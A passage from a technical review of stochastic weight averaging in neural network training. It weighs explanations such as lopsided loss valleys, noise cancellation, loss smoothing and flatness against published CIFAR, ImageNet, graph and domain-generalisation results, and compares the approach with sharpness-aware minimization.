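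He and colleagues extend their one-weight theorem to real networks by looking at one direction at a time. They correctly argue that only the gradient along a direction moves the weights along it, but this gradient also depends on all the other weights. Take the loss $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12h(x)y^2$, where $h$ is positive and falls as $x$ increases. The loss is symmetric along the line $y=0$, yet noise in $y$ pushes the average of $x$ toward larger $x$, where the curvature in $y$ is lower. Plots of the loss along single lines are therefore an incomplete guide to where the average goes.

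He and colleagues checked their assumption by plotting the loss along a fixed asymmetric direction at different points of a 200-epoch run. The curve's shape changed little after the first 40 epochs, which is reassuring, but the plots do not settle what influence the other directions have.

Dieuleveut and colleagues treat the displacement as an error to remove. In their setting each step uses a fresh example, so there is no train-test shift and no benefit to an average that misses the minimum. They run SGD at two learning rates, $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, and combine the averages as $2\bar w_\alpha-\bar w_{2\alpha}$, which cancels the leading part of the displacement. In the example with slopes 1 and 5, rates of 0.1 and 0.2 give averages of 0.2 and 0.4, so the combination is exactly 0.

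This correction would be a good test of the lopsided-basin explanation. If He and colleagues are right, applying it to an image classifier trained for many epochs should lower test accuracy, provided both averages are in the same basin. In a language model trained on each example only once, it should help slightly or make no difference.

### Restarting SGD from the average

In the most direct experiment in *Asymmetric Valleys*, He et al. ran SWA, then moved the average to the training minimum by continuing with SGD at a small learning rate. The CIFAR-100 results are accuracies in per cent. The DenseNet-100 figures appear only in the earlier version of the paper.

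| Network | Training, SWA | Training, after restart | Test, SWA | Test, after restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 94.98 | 97.52 | 78.94 | 78.29 |
| ResNet-164 | 97.48 | 99.12 | 80.69 | 76.56 |
| DenseNet-100 | 99.84 | 99.87 | 72.29 | 71.46 |

The restart raised the ResNet-110's training accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered its test accuracy by 0.65. It would have changed little if the basin were quadratic and averaging only cancelled batch noise, because a long average would then already be close to the training minimum. There was no barrier between the two solutions. The training loss rose gently from the restarted network towards the SWA solution and steeply in the other direction. He et al. saw the same pattern when they tilted this line by adding random directions to it, ten for each network and dataset.

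Nitanda, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?*, repeated the restart with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. After 600 epochs of training with averaging, they ran SGD for another 200 while lowering the learning rate from 0.02 to zero. Training loss fell, test loss rose, and test accuracy dropped from 83.35% to 82.42%.

ResNet-164's test accuracy fell by 4.13 points, while the other three networks lost between 0.65 and 0.93. It also ended almost two points below the 78.49% that conventional SGD reached with the same architecture in 2018. The restart must have done more than undo the averaging, or the run went wrong. He and colleagues don't report the spread between runs or explain the result, so it is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect.

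The restarts could also have caused overfitting, because they add training on images that the network has already seen many times. Extra training is not harmful in itself, since SWA's test accuracy kept rising when Izmailov and colleagues gave it one and a half times the usual budget. But an average lags behind SGD in flat directions, and a restart lets the weights catch up there. If catching up means fitting peculiarities of the training set, test accuracy would fall even in a symmetric basin. The lopsided loss curves favour He and colleagues' explanation, but the accuracies are compatible with both explanations.

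### Is the extra width an illusion?

He and colleagues also reinterpret the finding that SWA solutions are wider. In the example, moving 2 away from the minimum raises the loss by 2 on one side and 10 on the other, an average of 6. Moving the same distance from $w=1$ raises it by 2 on one side and 4 on the other, an average of 3. The point at 1 looks twice as wide, although both points are in the same valley. On this view, the apparent width of a solution depends largely on how far it is from the steep wall.

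He et al. make the same argument about batch size. Starting from a network trained with batches of 128 images for 200 epochs, they continued for 80 epochs with batches of 32. The resulting network had worse training accuracy and better test accuracy, and it looked wider along random rays, but there was no barrier between it and the original. They conclude that small batches help by finding a better position in a valley rather than a flatter valley. This is a weak reply to Keskar et al., who compared separate runs, because a network that continues from an existing solution is quite likely to stay in the same basin.

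"Illusion" is also too strong a word for SWA. Izmailov and colleagues had already found the SWA and SGD solutions in the same basin, and the loss does rise more slowly around the SWA solution. In the example, the expected test loss at $w$ is the mean of the training losses at $w-1$ and $w+1$. This equals the training loss at $w$ plus the average rise at a distance of 1, which measures width. The training minimum of a lopsided valley is close to the steep wall, so the middle of the low-loss region lies on the gentle side. Under both explanations, the good weights are in largely the same place.

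But asymmetry in a few directions cannot explain the 2018 ray plots. Those rays had random entries of both signs, and the loss is usually symmetric along such directions. A random ray in a space of millions of dimensions also has almost no component along any particular lopsided direction.

### Batch normalisation and the signs of the weights

In the earlier version of their paper, He and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation is a major cause of the asymmetry. Batch normalisation layers have a learned scale and offset for each channel. Directions that changed only these parameters were usually more lopsided than directions that changed only the other parameters.

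They then averaged only the batch normalisation parameters of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, which are 1.41% of the network's parameters. This improved test accuracy more than averaging the same number of other parameters chosen at random, but less than averaging every parameter. In a second test with two eight-layer ResNets, averaging improved both networks but helped the one with batch normalisation more.

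These results, which He and colleagues call preliminary, don't show that asymmetry is responsible. A single batch normalisation scale affects a whole channel, whereas most other weights affect one connection. Noise in the scales may therefore do more damage, in which case averaging them would help more than averaging other weights, even in a symmetric basin.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks*, traced the asymmetry more specifically to the batch normalisation scales. These normally start at one and are still positive at the end of training. The random vectors of He and colleagues have no negative entries, so moving along them increases all these scales, and moving the other way decreases them. The asymmetry almost disappeared when Li, Tang and colleagues started the scales from random values of both signs, and it was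 absent from a VGG-11 without batch normalisation.

They could restore the asymmetry in any network by giving each entry of a random direction the same sign as the corresponding weight. The loss then rose slowly as the weights grew and quickly as they shrank. This happened with and without batch normalisation, and also in large networks already trained on ImageNet, although the effect was weaker in AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. They argue that enlarging the weights tends to keep the same units active and the same class ranked first, while shrinking them and reversing their signs destroys the learned patterns. They offer simulations and partial calculations but no formal proof.

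Some of this asymmetry may come only from the choice of coordinates. Suppose a filter has two weights, both equal to 1, and is followed by batch normalisation, so that only its direction matters. Adding 0.5 to the first weight turns the filter by 11.3 degrees, while subtracting 0.5 turns it by 18.4 degrees. A loss that is symmetric in the angle will therefore look lopsided when plotted against that weight. If the train-test shift is also symmetric in the angle, there is no reason to move off the minimum. Like flatness, asymmetry depends on how the network is parameterised, and the theorem requires the shift to be symmetric in the same weights used to measure the asymmetry.

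Most language models do not use batch normalisation, but their normalisation layers usually also contain scales that start at one, so directions like those of He and colleagues could be lopsided in language models too. Li, Tang and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and the weak effect in their vision transformer suggests that any asymmetry in language models may be modest.

### Averaging as training on a smoothed loss

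Nitanda and colleagues approach the displacement differently. They show that SGD on the training loss behaves like SGD on a smoothed version of it, using a change of variables from earlier work by Robert Kleinberg, Yuanzhi Li and Yang Yuan. Split each step of SGD into an exact gradient step and a noise step:

$$z_t=w_t-\alpha\nabla L(w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=z_t-\alpha\xi_t.$$

Now follow the intermediate points $z_t$ instead of the iterates. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

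$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\alpha\xi_t-\alpha\nabla L(z_t-\alpha\xi_t).$$

Each update uses the gradient at a randomly displaced point. If the noise has the same distribution everywhere, the expected value of this gradient is the gradient of

$$F(z)=\mathbb E\,[L(z-\alpha\xi)]\;\approx\; L(z)+\tfrac12\alpha^2\operatorname{tr}\!\big(H(z)\Sigma\big).$$

$F$ is the training loss averaged over a small neighbourhood, whose size grows with the learning rate. $F$ is higher where the loss curves upwards in noisy directions, so its minimum is on the gentle side of a lopsided valley. The expected test loss under a random shift has the same form, with the covariance of the shift in place of $\alpha^2\Sigma$. Both the noise and the shift come from differences between examples, so it is plausible that minimising $F$ also lowers the test loss. Over a long training run, the mean of the $z_t$ approaches the mean of the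 iterates, because the noise terms separating them average out.

The main theorem bounds the distance from the average to the minimum $z^*$ of $F$. Let $D$ be the root mean square distance of the $z_t$ from $z^*$, $\mu$ the lowest curvature of $F$ at $z^*$, and $M$ a measure of how quickly the gradient of $F$ departs from linear. In the simplest case, where the noise is the same everywhere and the gradient is close to linear near $z^*$, the average of a long run is within $MD^2/\mu$ of $z^*$ in expectation. This bound is much smaller than $D$ if $D$ is small compared with $\mu/M$.

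Nitanda and colleagues illustrate the theorem with loss functions of a single weight. In one example, the loss is a parabola with a narrow bump at its centre, which creates a dip on either side. Smoothing removes the bump, so $F$ has a single minimum at zero. In their simulation with a bump of half-width 0.2, both SGD and its average settled in one of the dips at a learning rate of 0.01. At a rate of 0.2, SGD moved across the whole valley, while its average was very close to zero. The average was therefore on top of the bump, where the training loss is 0.04, compared with about 0.017 at the bottom of the dips.

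The theorem requires the learning rate to be at most half the reciprocal of the largest curvature. Nitanda and colleagues point out that gradient descent without noise often drives the largest curvature of a network up to about $2/\alpha$, four times what the theorem allows. To estimate $D$, they also assume that the gradient of $F$ pulls the weights back towards $z^*$ from everywhere, with a strength at least proportional to their distance from it. They accept that neural networks are unlikely to satisfy this condition perfectly, although it is more plausible within a single basin.

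In a smooth lopsided valley, the average also goes well past the minimum of $F$. For example, if a single weight has a curvature of 1 at the minimum of the loss, falling by 1 per unit to the right, with noise of variance 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the minimum of $F$ is at about 0.005. The displacement formula, without its small-rate approximation, puts the average at about 0.026. The theorem still holds, since the iterates are typically about 0.2 away. But $F$ smooths the loss only by the noise of a single step, whereas the average is closer to the minimum of a loss smoothed by the full spread of the iterates.

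In their main experiments, Nitanda and colleagues trained three image classifiers for 400 epochs and averaged the weights over the last 100. The CIFAR-100 results are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method and final learning rate | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 0.0008 | 80.83 | 81.81 | 81.43 |
| Averaged SGD, 0.0008 | 82.13 | 83.13 | 84.23 |
| Averaged SGD, 0.02 | 82.87 | 84.23 | 85.12 |

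The higher learning rate gives the better average every time, as the theory suggests, except on CIFAR-10. There, averaging with a ResNet-50 reached 96.89% accuracy at a final rate of 0.004 and 96.27% at 0.02, compared with 95.95% for SGD. Nitanda and colleagues suspect that strong smoothing hurts on easier datasets. They also plotted the training loss along the line between an averaged network and one restarted from it. Smoothing this loss with artificial noise moved its minimum toward the side where the loss rises more slowly and made the curve look more like the test loss.

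The size of the gains is harder to reconcile with the theory. The smoothing term in $F$ is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so with the same noise and curvature it would be 625 times smaller at a learning rate of 0.0008 than at 0.02. Yet averaging at the lower rate gave between 55% and 76% of the improvement over SGD. Smoothing by the noise of the final epochs may explain why the higher rate does better, but most of the gain from averaging in these runs probably comes from something else.

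## Separating the averaging from the high learning rate

SWA averages iterates and collects them at a high learning rate. The 2018 baseline did neither, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. This matters because a high learning rate alone might take SGD to a wider region, and averaging might cancel noise in a region of any shape.

In *Stochastic Weight Averaging Revisited*, Guo, Jin and Liu (2022) try to separate the effect of averaging from that of the high learning rate. They explicitly compare variance reduction and wider optima as explanations, and conclude that averaging reduces variance while the high learning rate explores the loss surface. Their question is the right one, but they can't answer it with most of their experiments.

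SWA also differs from classical averaging in using only one iterate per epoch, but this seems to matter little. *Iterative Averaging in the Quest for Best Test Error* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Granziol and colleagues, compared SWA with averaging every iterate. The results were almost identical, with SWA slightly ahead.

### Why the two effects do not add up

A full test needs four networks: the last iterate and the average, each at a low and a high learning rate. The effects of averaging and learning rate interact even in a quadratic basin, where only noise matters. For one weight with curvature 1 and gradient noise of variance 1, with the average taken over 1,000 steps, the excess losses are as follows.

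| | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | 0.0025 | 0.026 |
| Average | 0.00045 | 0.0005 |

Averaging lowers the loss by about 0.002 at the low learning rate and 0.026 at the high one. The high rate adds 0.024 to the loss of a single iterate but almost nothing to the loss of the average, so the measured benefit of averaging depends on the learning rate.

The same thing happened in the 2018 run of a Wide ResNet at a fixed learning rate. The single iterates' test accuracy was about 16 points lower at the high rate than with conventional training, and averaging then raised it by about 17 points.

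*There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) works out when noisier iterates are worth including. It assumes independent iterates around a fixed optimum, with variance proportional to the learning rate. Adding $m$ iterates from a high rate to an average of $n$ iterates from a low rate then reduces the expected squared error only if

$$m > n\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{high}}}{\alpha_{\text{low}}}-2\right).$$

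If the high rate is five times the low one, adding high-rate iterates to an average of ten low-rate iterates helps only when more than 30 are added. In this model, a high learning rate has only disadvantages. Any benefit must come from something the model leaves out, such as faster progress, less correlated iterates or a better region of weight space.

### Results after short and long training

Guo and colleagues compared the test accuracy of the network from which SWA starts, the single iterates collected once per epoch at the SWA learning rate, and the average of those iterates. They attribute the difference between the first two to the learning rate, and any further gain to averaging. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-164 and Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They switched off weight decay and momentum (which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one) so that neither would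 affect the comparison.

In one set of runs, SWA began after 30 epochs, well before SGD had converged. The individual iterates were already far more accurate than the starting network, and averaging raised accuracy further. An early version of the paper gives single figures for CIFAR-100, with VGG-16 going from 55.57% to 65.98% and the Wide ResNet from 75.33% to 80.59%. The later version gives means and spreads over repeated runs. Double and triple SWA restart SGD from the average once or twice.

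| Network | SGD before SWA | SWA | Double SWA | Triple SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.28 ± 0.62 | 65.89 ± 0.24 | 68.44 ± 0.25 | 68.68 ± 0.16 |
| ResNet-164 | 70.55 ± 0.84 | 76.45 ± 0.63 | 77.26 ± 0.49 | 77.33 ± 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 76.30 ± 0.81 | 80.95 ± 0.27 | 81.18 ± 0.14 | 81.11 ± 0.12 |

These gains are large, and much of the improvement comes before any averaging. But the SWA iterates also had more training than the starting network. After 30 epochs, VGG-16 would probably have improved at almost any sensible learning rate. There is no control run that continues from the same point for the same number of epochs with an ordinary decaying rate. Without one, the gain credited to the learning rate includes the gain from extra training.

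When SWA began after SGD had converged, neither the high learning rate nor averaging brought a clear benefit. In one run, ResNet-164 levelled off at 89.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 120 epochs, and SWA from epoch 140 gave 89.17%, a difference of seven of the 10,000 test images. A nine-layer network scored 68.0% without SWA and 67.9% or 68.0% with it, depending on how long SWA ran.

Guo and colleagues infer that SWA helps when the earlier training is incomplete, because the iterates then spread over a wide area. After convergence, they argue, the iterates stay close to a single optimum, so averaging them helps little. Their ImageNet results don't fit this pattern well. They started from four networks that PyTorch supplies fully trained, yet the single iterates were much more accurate than the starting networks. Averaging then improved the results for every network except VGG-16.

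### What switching off momentum does

Removing a momentum factor of 0.9 while keeping the same learning rate schedule is much like cutting the learning rate to a tenth. With momentum, each gradient eventually moves the weights by $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ times as much as it would without it. In the quadratic model at a small learning rate, the variance of the iterates is also ten times as large. Guo and colleagues took their SWA schedule from the 2018 work and, for the ResNet-164 run, used its code with momentum and weight decay turned off, so their test of a high learning rate after convergence in effect used a much lower one.

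Removing weight decay has a similar effect in a network with batch normalisation. Each step slightly increases the norm of the scale-invariant weights, and nothing reduces it, so later steps change their direction less and less. Guo and colleagues also say that in these cases the batch gradients were all close to zero, so SGD hardly moved.

Both explanations predict no gain from averaging once SGD has converged, since there is little noise to cancel and SGD isn't moving around the edge of a low-loss region. The converged runs therefore show that SWA can fail, but they don't help us choose between variance reduction and wider optima.

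In the journal version, published under the same title, Guo, Jin and Liu (2023) explain the effect of momentum differently. Even at a minimum, where the current gradient is close to zero, a large earlier update could carry the weights away and make them oscillate. They suggest that this is why the 2018 iterates lay at the edge of a flat valley. But a leftover update shrinks by 10% per step, and an epoch on CIFAR has about 390 steps with their batch size, so the update would be negligible long before SWA collected the next iterate. Momentum has a lasting effect only because it also amplifies the new noise at every step.

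### Graphs and text

All the experiments in the 2018 paper used images. Guo and colleagues tried other kinds of data, and SWA sometimes did worse than the usual optimiser.

SWA's largest drop in accuracy was on MUTAG, a set of molecules represented as graphs of atoms and bonds. A graph network trained for 300 epochs with Adam, an adaptive relative of SGD, reached 89%. Replacing the last 30 epochs with SWA gave 84%. But MUTAG has only 188 molecules. If the test set was a tenth of them, as is common, the results differ by one molecule, with 17 correct out of 19 for Adam and 16 for SWA.

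On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the language model RoBERTa scored 87.98% on average with SGD and 87.50% with SWA. SWA started only at epoch 45 of 50, so it had few iterates to average. Guo and colleagues give no spread for either result.

The other graph experiments are more informative because they include spreads. Three kinds of network classified the nodes of three graphs, and SWA was ahead in five of the nine comparisons. In eight of the nine, the difference was smaller than the larger of the two spreads. The exception was GraphSAGE on the Cora dataset, where SWA was 0.9 points behind. In whole-graph classification, SWA was ahead in five of six comparisons, by 0.47 to 1.19 points, and behind by 1.02 points in the sixth.

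These results support the modest statement that SWA does not always beat Adam. They say very little about why.

### Accuracy is not a measure of width

Guo and colleagues conclude from these accuracies that SWA does not always find wider optima than SGD. In the journal version, they explicitly infer that when SWA did not do better on test data, it could not have found a wider optimum.

This assumes that reaching a wider region helps, which is the point in dispute. SWA might reach one and still gain nothing, and the geometric explanation would then be right about where the average lands but wrong that landing there helps. The journal version gives a reason to expect this on graph data, where its results agree with Kaddour and colleagues' finding that the minima of training and test loss are uncorrelated. A central position would then be no advantage, however wide the region.

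The journal version also justifies using test accuracy to measure generalisation by stating that SWA and the SGD run before it have the same training error. However, Izmailov and colleagues often found a higher training loss for SWA in 2018, which suggests that the training errors differ.

The evidence for variance reduction is no better. In every experiment the averaged network was more accurate than the *worst* of the single iterates, and Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that averaging works like tail averaging. But an iterate picked at random from 20 would also beat the worst one 19 times out of 20. To show that averaging reduces variance, one has to repeat the whole procedure and measure how much the averages differ.

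Their tables allow a rough version of that test. In the short CIFAR-100 runs, the spread in accuracy between repetitions fell from 0.62 to 0.24 for VGG-16 and from 0.81 to 0.27 for the Wide ResNet. This is better evidence than the comparison with the worst iterate, although extra training may also have made the runs more alike. The spread was smaller with SWA in nine of the 15 graph comparisons and larger in six.

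### Periodic SWA

If iterates from incomplete training spread over a wide area, the loss surface may have some large-scale structure that averaging can exploit early in training. Guo and colleagues devised periodic SWA to test this idea. SGD trains as usual for the first 40 epochs. Then, in each period of 20 epochs, the method collects one iterate per epoch, averages these iterates, and starts the next period from the average. This changes the path that SGD takes, whereas ordinary SWA never feeds its average back into training.

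With momentum and weight decay restored, periodic SWA was much more accurate than SGD early in training on both CIFAR datasets, but their accuracies were indistinguishable by the end. Guo and colleagues recommend periodic SWA only when the training budget is too small for SGD to converge. They interpret its early lead as evidence of global structure in the loss surface.

Noise cancellation would produce the same early lead, because an average of recent iterates beats the latest one while the learning rate is high, even in a single quadratic bowl. The proper comparison is with an average of the same SGD run without restarts.

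Double and triple SWA divide a fixed number of steps into two or three such periods. In the short runs, double SWA beat ordinary SWA by 2.55 points for VGG-16 and by 0.23 for the Wide ResNet. Dropping the poor early iterates might have given most of this improvement without any restart, since ordinary SWA weights all its iterates equally, while double SWA averages only the second half plus one starting point. Triple SWA was within 0.24 points of double SWA for all three networks.

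Guo and colleagues plotted training loss and test error along the line from the SWA solution to the double or triple SWA solution, as Izmailov and colleagues had done between the SGD and SWA solutions. The repeated versions ended in flatter places after incomplete training, but not after convergence. But these lines join one average to another, so they can't show whether averaging itself finds a wider region than SGD does.

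In a later experiment, restarting from an average lowered accuracy. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and replaced its weights with their EMA once per epoch. The final iterate's held-out accuracy fell from 75.83% to 74.47%, and the EMA did worse as well. They suggest that the average is only a good point near the current iterates, not a step towards a better region. Lag may also have contributed, because their EMA reached back about six epochs on average, so every restart undid some recent progress. Periodic SWA restarts much less often, so this result doesn't refute it, but it is evidence against the idea that restarting from an average generally helps SGD find better regions.

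### How the conclusion changed

The early version of the paper ends with a new geometric explanation of SWA, in which the learning rate finds large-scale structures and averaging exploits them. It claims to overturn the accepted theory of wider optima. It also says that averaging always helps reduce variance, and that this reconciles the two views.

The later 2022 version no longer claims to overturn anything. Its abstract makes the much weaker claim that averaging "does not always lead to wide optima". It keeps the combination of exploring and exploiting, but adds the caveat that the findings lack theoretical support and may not hold for every task.

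The journal version's abstract drops even the remark about wide optima. It says the high learning rate explores more widely than the preceding SGD, which may be underfitted because it was trained too briefly. The discussion says averaging can "occasionally" lead to wider optima. This last version is the easiest to defend, and it is consistent with both explanations.

Other researchers still cite the work for the stronger claim. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, describe it as challenging the flat-minima account on the grounds that averaging mainly reduces variance. They connect it with the Gaussian picture of Mandt and colleagues, which they use in their own theory.

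Huang and colleagues' theory concerns networks trained on transformed copies of the data, such as rotated images. When the input to an equivariant network is rotated, the output rotates with it or, in classification, the label stays the same. Training on rotated copies makes a network only approximately equivariant. They show that, for very wide and well-trained networks, SWA improves equivariance by more than its general improvement in loss would suggest. Experiments on five image datasets with seven kinds of model support this result.

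This result supports the noise model, and it comes from well-trained networks, where Guo and colleagues found no benefit. But it doesn't rule out the geometric explanation, because symmetric data make the loss symmetric, and the network at the middle of a symmetric region is itself symmetric.

### Holding one factor fixed

Nitanda and colleagues argue that the learning rate sets the amount of smoothing, while averaging brings the weights closer to the minimum of the smoothed loss. They prove that if the gradient noise never dies out and the learning rate is small enough, the typical distance between SGD's intermediate points and the smoothed minimum stays at least proportional to the learning rate. A high rate can therefore produce a smoothed loss with a better minimum while keeping the individual iterates away from it.

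Their CIFAR-100 runs fit this division. Averaging at a low final learning rate produced more than half of the improvement over SGD, and raising the rate produced the rest. In Guo and colleagues' converged runs, by contrast, averaging did not help much without a high learning rate.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues also kept momentum and weight decay, and found that averaging helped fully trained networks. Their baseline lowered the learning rate to nearly zero along a cosine curve. The EMA used the same schedule, but they stopped it earlier, at the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out images. They compared the two by test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

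| Network | SGD, fully decayed | EMA, stopped early | SWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.63 ± 0.14 | 78.55 ± 0.28 | 78.69 ± 0.25 |
| VGG-16 | 72.82 ± 0.17 | 73.64 ± 0.13 | 73.28 ± 0.19 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 81.07 ± 0.12 | 82.72 ± 0.16 | 82.71 ± 0.19 |

If averaging only cancelled batch noise, a fully decayed run should do about as well as the average. The decayed run did worse for all three networks, and by 1.6 points for the Wide ResNet. The result for ResNet-164 without momentum or weight decay therefore seems to come from that unusual setting. On CIFAR-10, Morales-Brotons and colleagues got 95.25% from a much shallower ResNet before any averaging, six points more than Guo and colleagues got from theirs.

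In their clearest separation of the two factors, neither a high learning rate nor averaging was enough alone. They trained a ResNet-34 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which about 40% of the training labels are wrong. Without averaging, its accuracy on correctly labelled test images never exceeded about 55.5%, whether the learning rate was high or low. The EMA reached 65.15% at epoch 100, when the rate was still about 0.4, then fell back to 55.5% as the rate decayed.

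Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested whether the EMA at epoch 100 simply had less time to memorise wrong labels. They continued training a ResNet-18 past its best epoch, once with the usual decay and once at a constant learning rate, and found that the decay caused the overfitting, not the additional epochs. The short runs of Guo and colleagues lacked this control. The result also counts against the purely statistical explanation, because in a quadratic basin a long average at a constant rate would settle at the same training minimum as a decayed run and memorise the same labels.

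Averaging in these experiments also reduced prediction variance. Separately trained Wide ResNets predicted different classes for 15.7% of CIFAR-100 test images with SGD, and for 8.9% with an EMA stopped at the lowest validation loss. But lower variance did not always come with better accuracy. For VGG-16, disagreement fell from 23.7% to 20.1% while accuracy dropped from 72.8% to 72.1%.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation by noise at high learning rates, citing the idea that such noise favours flat regions. They found that averaging reaches a better solution than the decayed run, but they did not measure curvature, so their results do not show that this solution is flatter.

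*Seeking Flat Minima with Mean Teacher on Semi- and Weakly-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2023), a study of object detection, compared the flatness of a network with that of an EMA of its weights from the same run. The EMA did not influence training in this test, so both networks came from the same path and the same learning rates. The EMA reached a flatter minimum and performed better, which suggests that averaging can increase flatness without a change in the learning rate.

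This result is hard to reconcile with a strict division in which only the learning rate affects width. But the comparison favors averaging, because it is made against a noisy iterate. Such an iterate lies on a slope, and some measures of flatness count slope as well as curvature. A fully decayed run would be a stricter comparison, since decay removes most of the noise without averaging.

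## Comparison with methods that seek flatness directly

If averaging improves a network because it leads to flatter weights, a method that reaches equally flat weights without averaging should improve it just as much. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is the best-known method that seeks flat weights directly. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) lists both SAM, which optimises sharpness, and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) as ways of finding flatter solutions.

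### How SAM works

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM instead lowers the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them, which *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) writes as

$$L^{\text{SAM}}(w)=\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon).$$

When two minima have the same loss, the ordinary training objective does not favor the wider one. SAM's objective does, because it uses the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights, which is lower around the wider minimum.

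Searching the whole neighbourhood at every step would take far too long. SAM treats the loss as a straight slope over this short distance, so the worst point lies directly uphill, at $w+\hat\epsilon$ with

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}.$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient at the perturbed weights $w_t+\hat\epsilon$ and applies it to the original weights, $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t+\hat\epsilon)$. Each step needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the training compute.

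SAM normally returns its last iterate. It computes both gradients in each step from a random batch, so this iterate is noisy, as SGD's is. A SAM network may therefore do worse than an averaged one even when the two are equally flat.

### Averaging on unfamiliar kinds of image

The strongest claims that flatness causes averaging's success come from domain generalisation, where a network trains on several kinds of image and must classify a kind it has never seen. The PACS dataset, for instance, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and researchers train on three of these and test on the fourth. Cha, Chun and colleagues conjecture in *SWAD* that flatness matters more here than usual because the training and test losses differ more.

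Stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD) averages the weights after every step instead of once per epoch or less often. It starts averaging when the loss on held-out images from the training domains stops falling. It stops once that loss has stayed, for several checks, 20% or 30% above its level when averaging began.

On PACS and a second dataset, VLCS, averaging every step of a fixed 1,000-step window gave a mean accuracy of 81.7% on unseen domains, and averaging every hundredth step gave 81.6%. We would expect such a small difference if neighbouring iterates share most of their errors. The difference was larger when the window was chosen by held-out loss (83.0% and 82.2%), perhaps because a shorter window leaves too few iterates when they are 100 steps apart.

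Cha and colleagues measured flatness by moving the weights a given distance in 100 random directions and averaging the change in loss. By this measure, SWAD produced flatter weights than SAM, SWA or plain training in every comparison on PACS.

### The bound behind SWAD

The theoretical argument is an upper limit on the loss $L_T$ on an unseen domain. For losses between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

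$$L_T(w)<\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\gamma}L(w+\epsilon)+\tfrac12\,\overline{\text{Div}}+\max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The first term is the worst training loss within distance $\gamma$, which SAM also minimises. $\overline{\text{Div}}$ is the average difference between the training domains and the unseen one, on a scale from 0 to 2. In the last term, $m$ is the number of training images and $N$ is the number of small regions needed to cover the space of possible weights. Each $v_k$ measures how flexible the networks in region $k$ are.

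The bound is far too loose to explain the results. A computer can tell photographs from sketches almost perfectly, so half the divergence between them is close to 1, which is already the largest loss possible. The last term is even larger, because it depends on $N = (D/\gamma)^d$, where $D$ is the diameter of the weight space and $d$ is the number of weights, about 23 million for the ResNet-50 used here. Even if $D$ were only three times $\gamma$, the last term would be about 50 for the 10,000 images of PACS. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that this term grows without limit as $\gamma$ shrinks, and attribute this to the looseness of their proof technique.

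*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection. The bound adds the flatness term to the divergence between domains, so reducing the flatness term by 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.1 however unfamiliar the new domain is. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect flatness to help *more* on unfamiliar images.

### SAM and SWAD on five datasets

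Cha and colleagues compared the methods on DomainBed, a benchmark with a common training protocol for domain generalisation. The figures are percentage accuracies on unseen domains.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
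| SWAD with SAM | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

SWAD improves on plain training by 3.6 points, three times as much as SAM does. Adding SAM to SWAD lowers its mean accuracy by 1.4 points. If flatness were the whole explanation, combining two methods that seek it should not cause such a drop.

The gains are somewhat smaller than they look. Cha and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet, while the plain baseline in the table had 5,000. When they reran plain training for 15,000 steps, its accuracy rose from 40.9% to 44.0%. Their reruns of plain training averaged 64.2% across all five datasets, which reduces SWAD's lead to 2.7 points. If SAM also had the longer training on DomainNet, its lead over plain training is 0.3 points. The combination of SWAD and SAM was also at a disadvantage because they did not tune SAM's settings for it. But they did not tune CORAL for use with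 SWAD either, and that combination reached 67.3%. CORAL is a method that makes a network's internal features more alike across domains.

In a separate experiment on PACS, SAM improved accuracy much less than SWAD on unseen domains. On new images from the training domains, SAM raised accuracy from 96.6% to 97.4%, close to SWAD's 97.7%. On unseen domains, SAM raised it from 85.3% to only 85.5%, while SWAD reached 87.1%. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the iterates of a run less diverse, which reduces the benefit of averaging them.

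### Averaging weights as a way of averaging predictions

Ramé and colleagues turn this suggestion into a theory. An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and averages their predictions, which usually works better than a single network but multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. Averaging the networks' weights can approximate an ensemble while running only one network.

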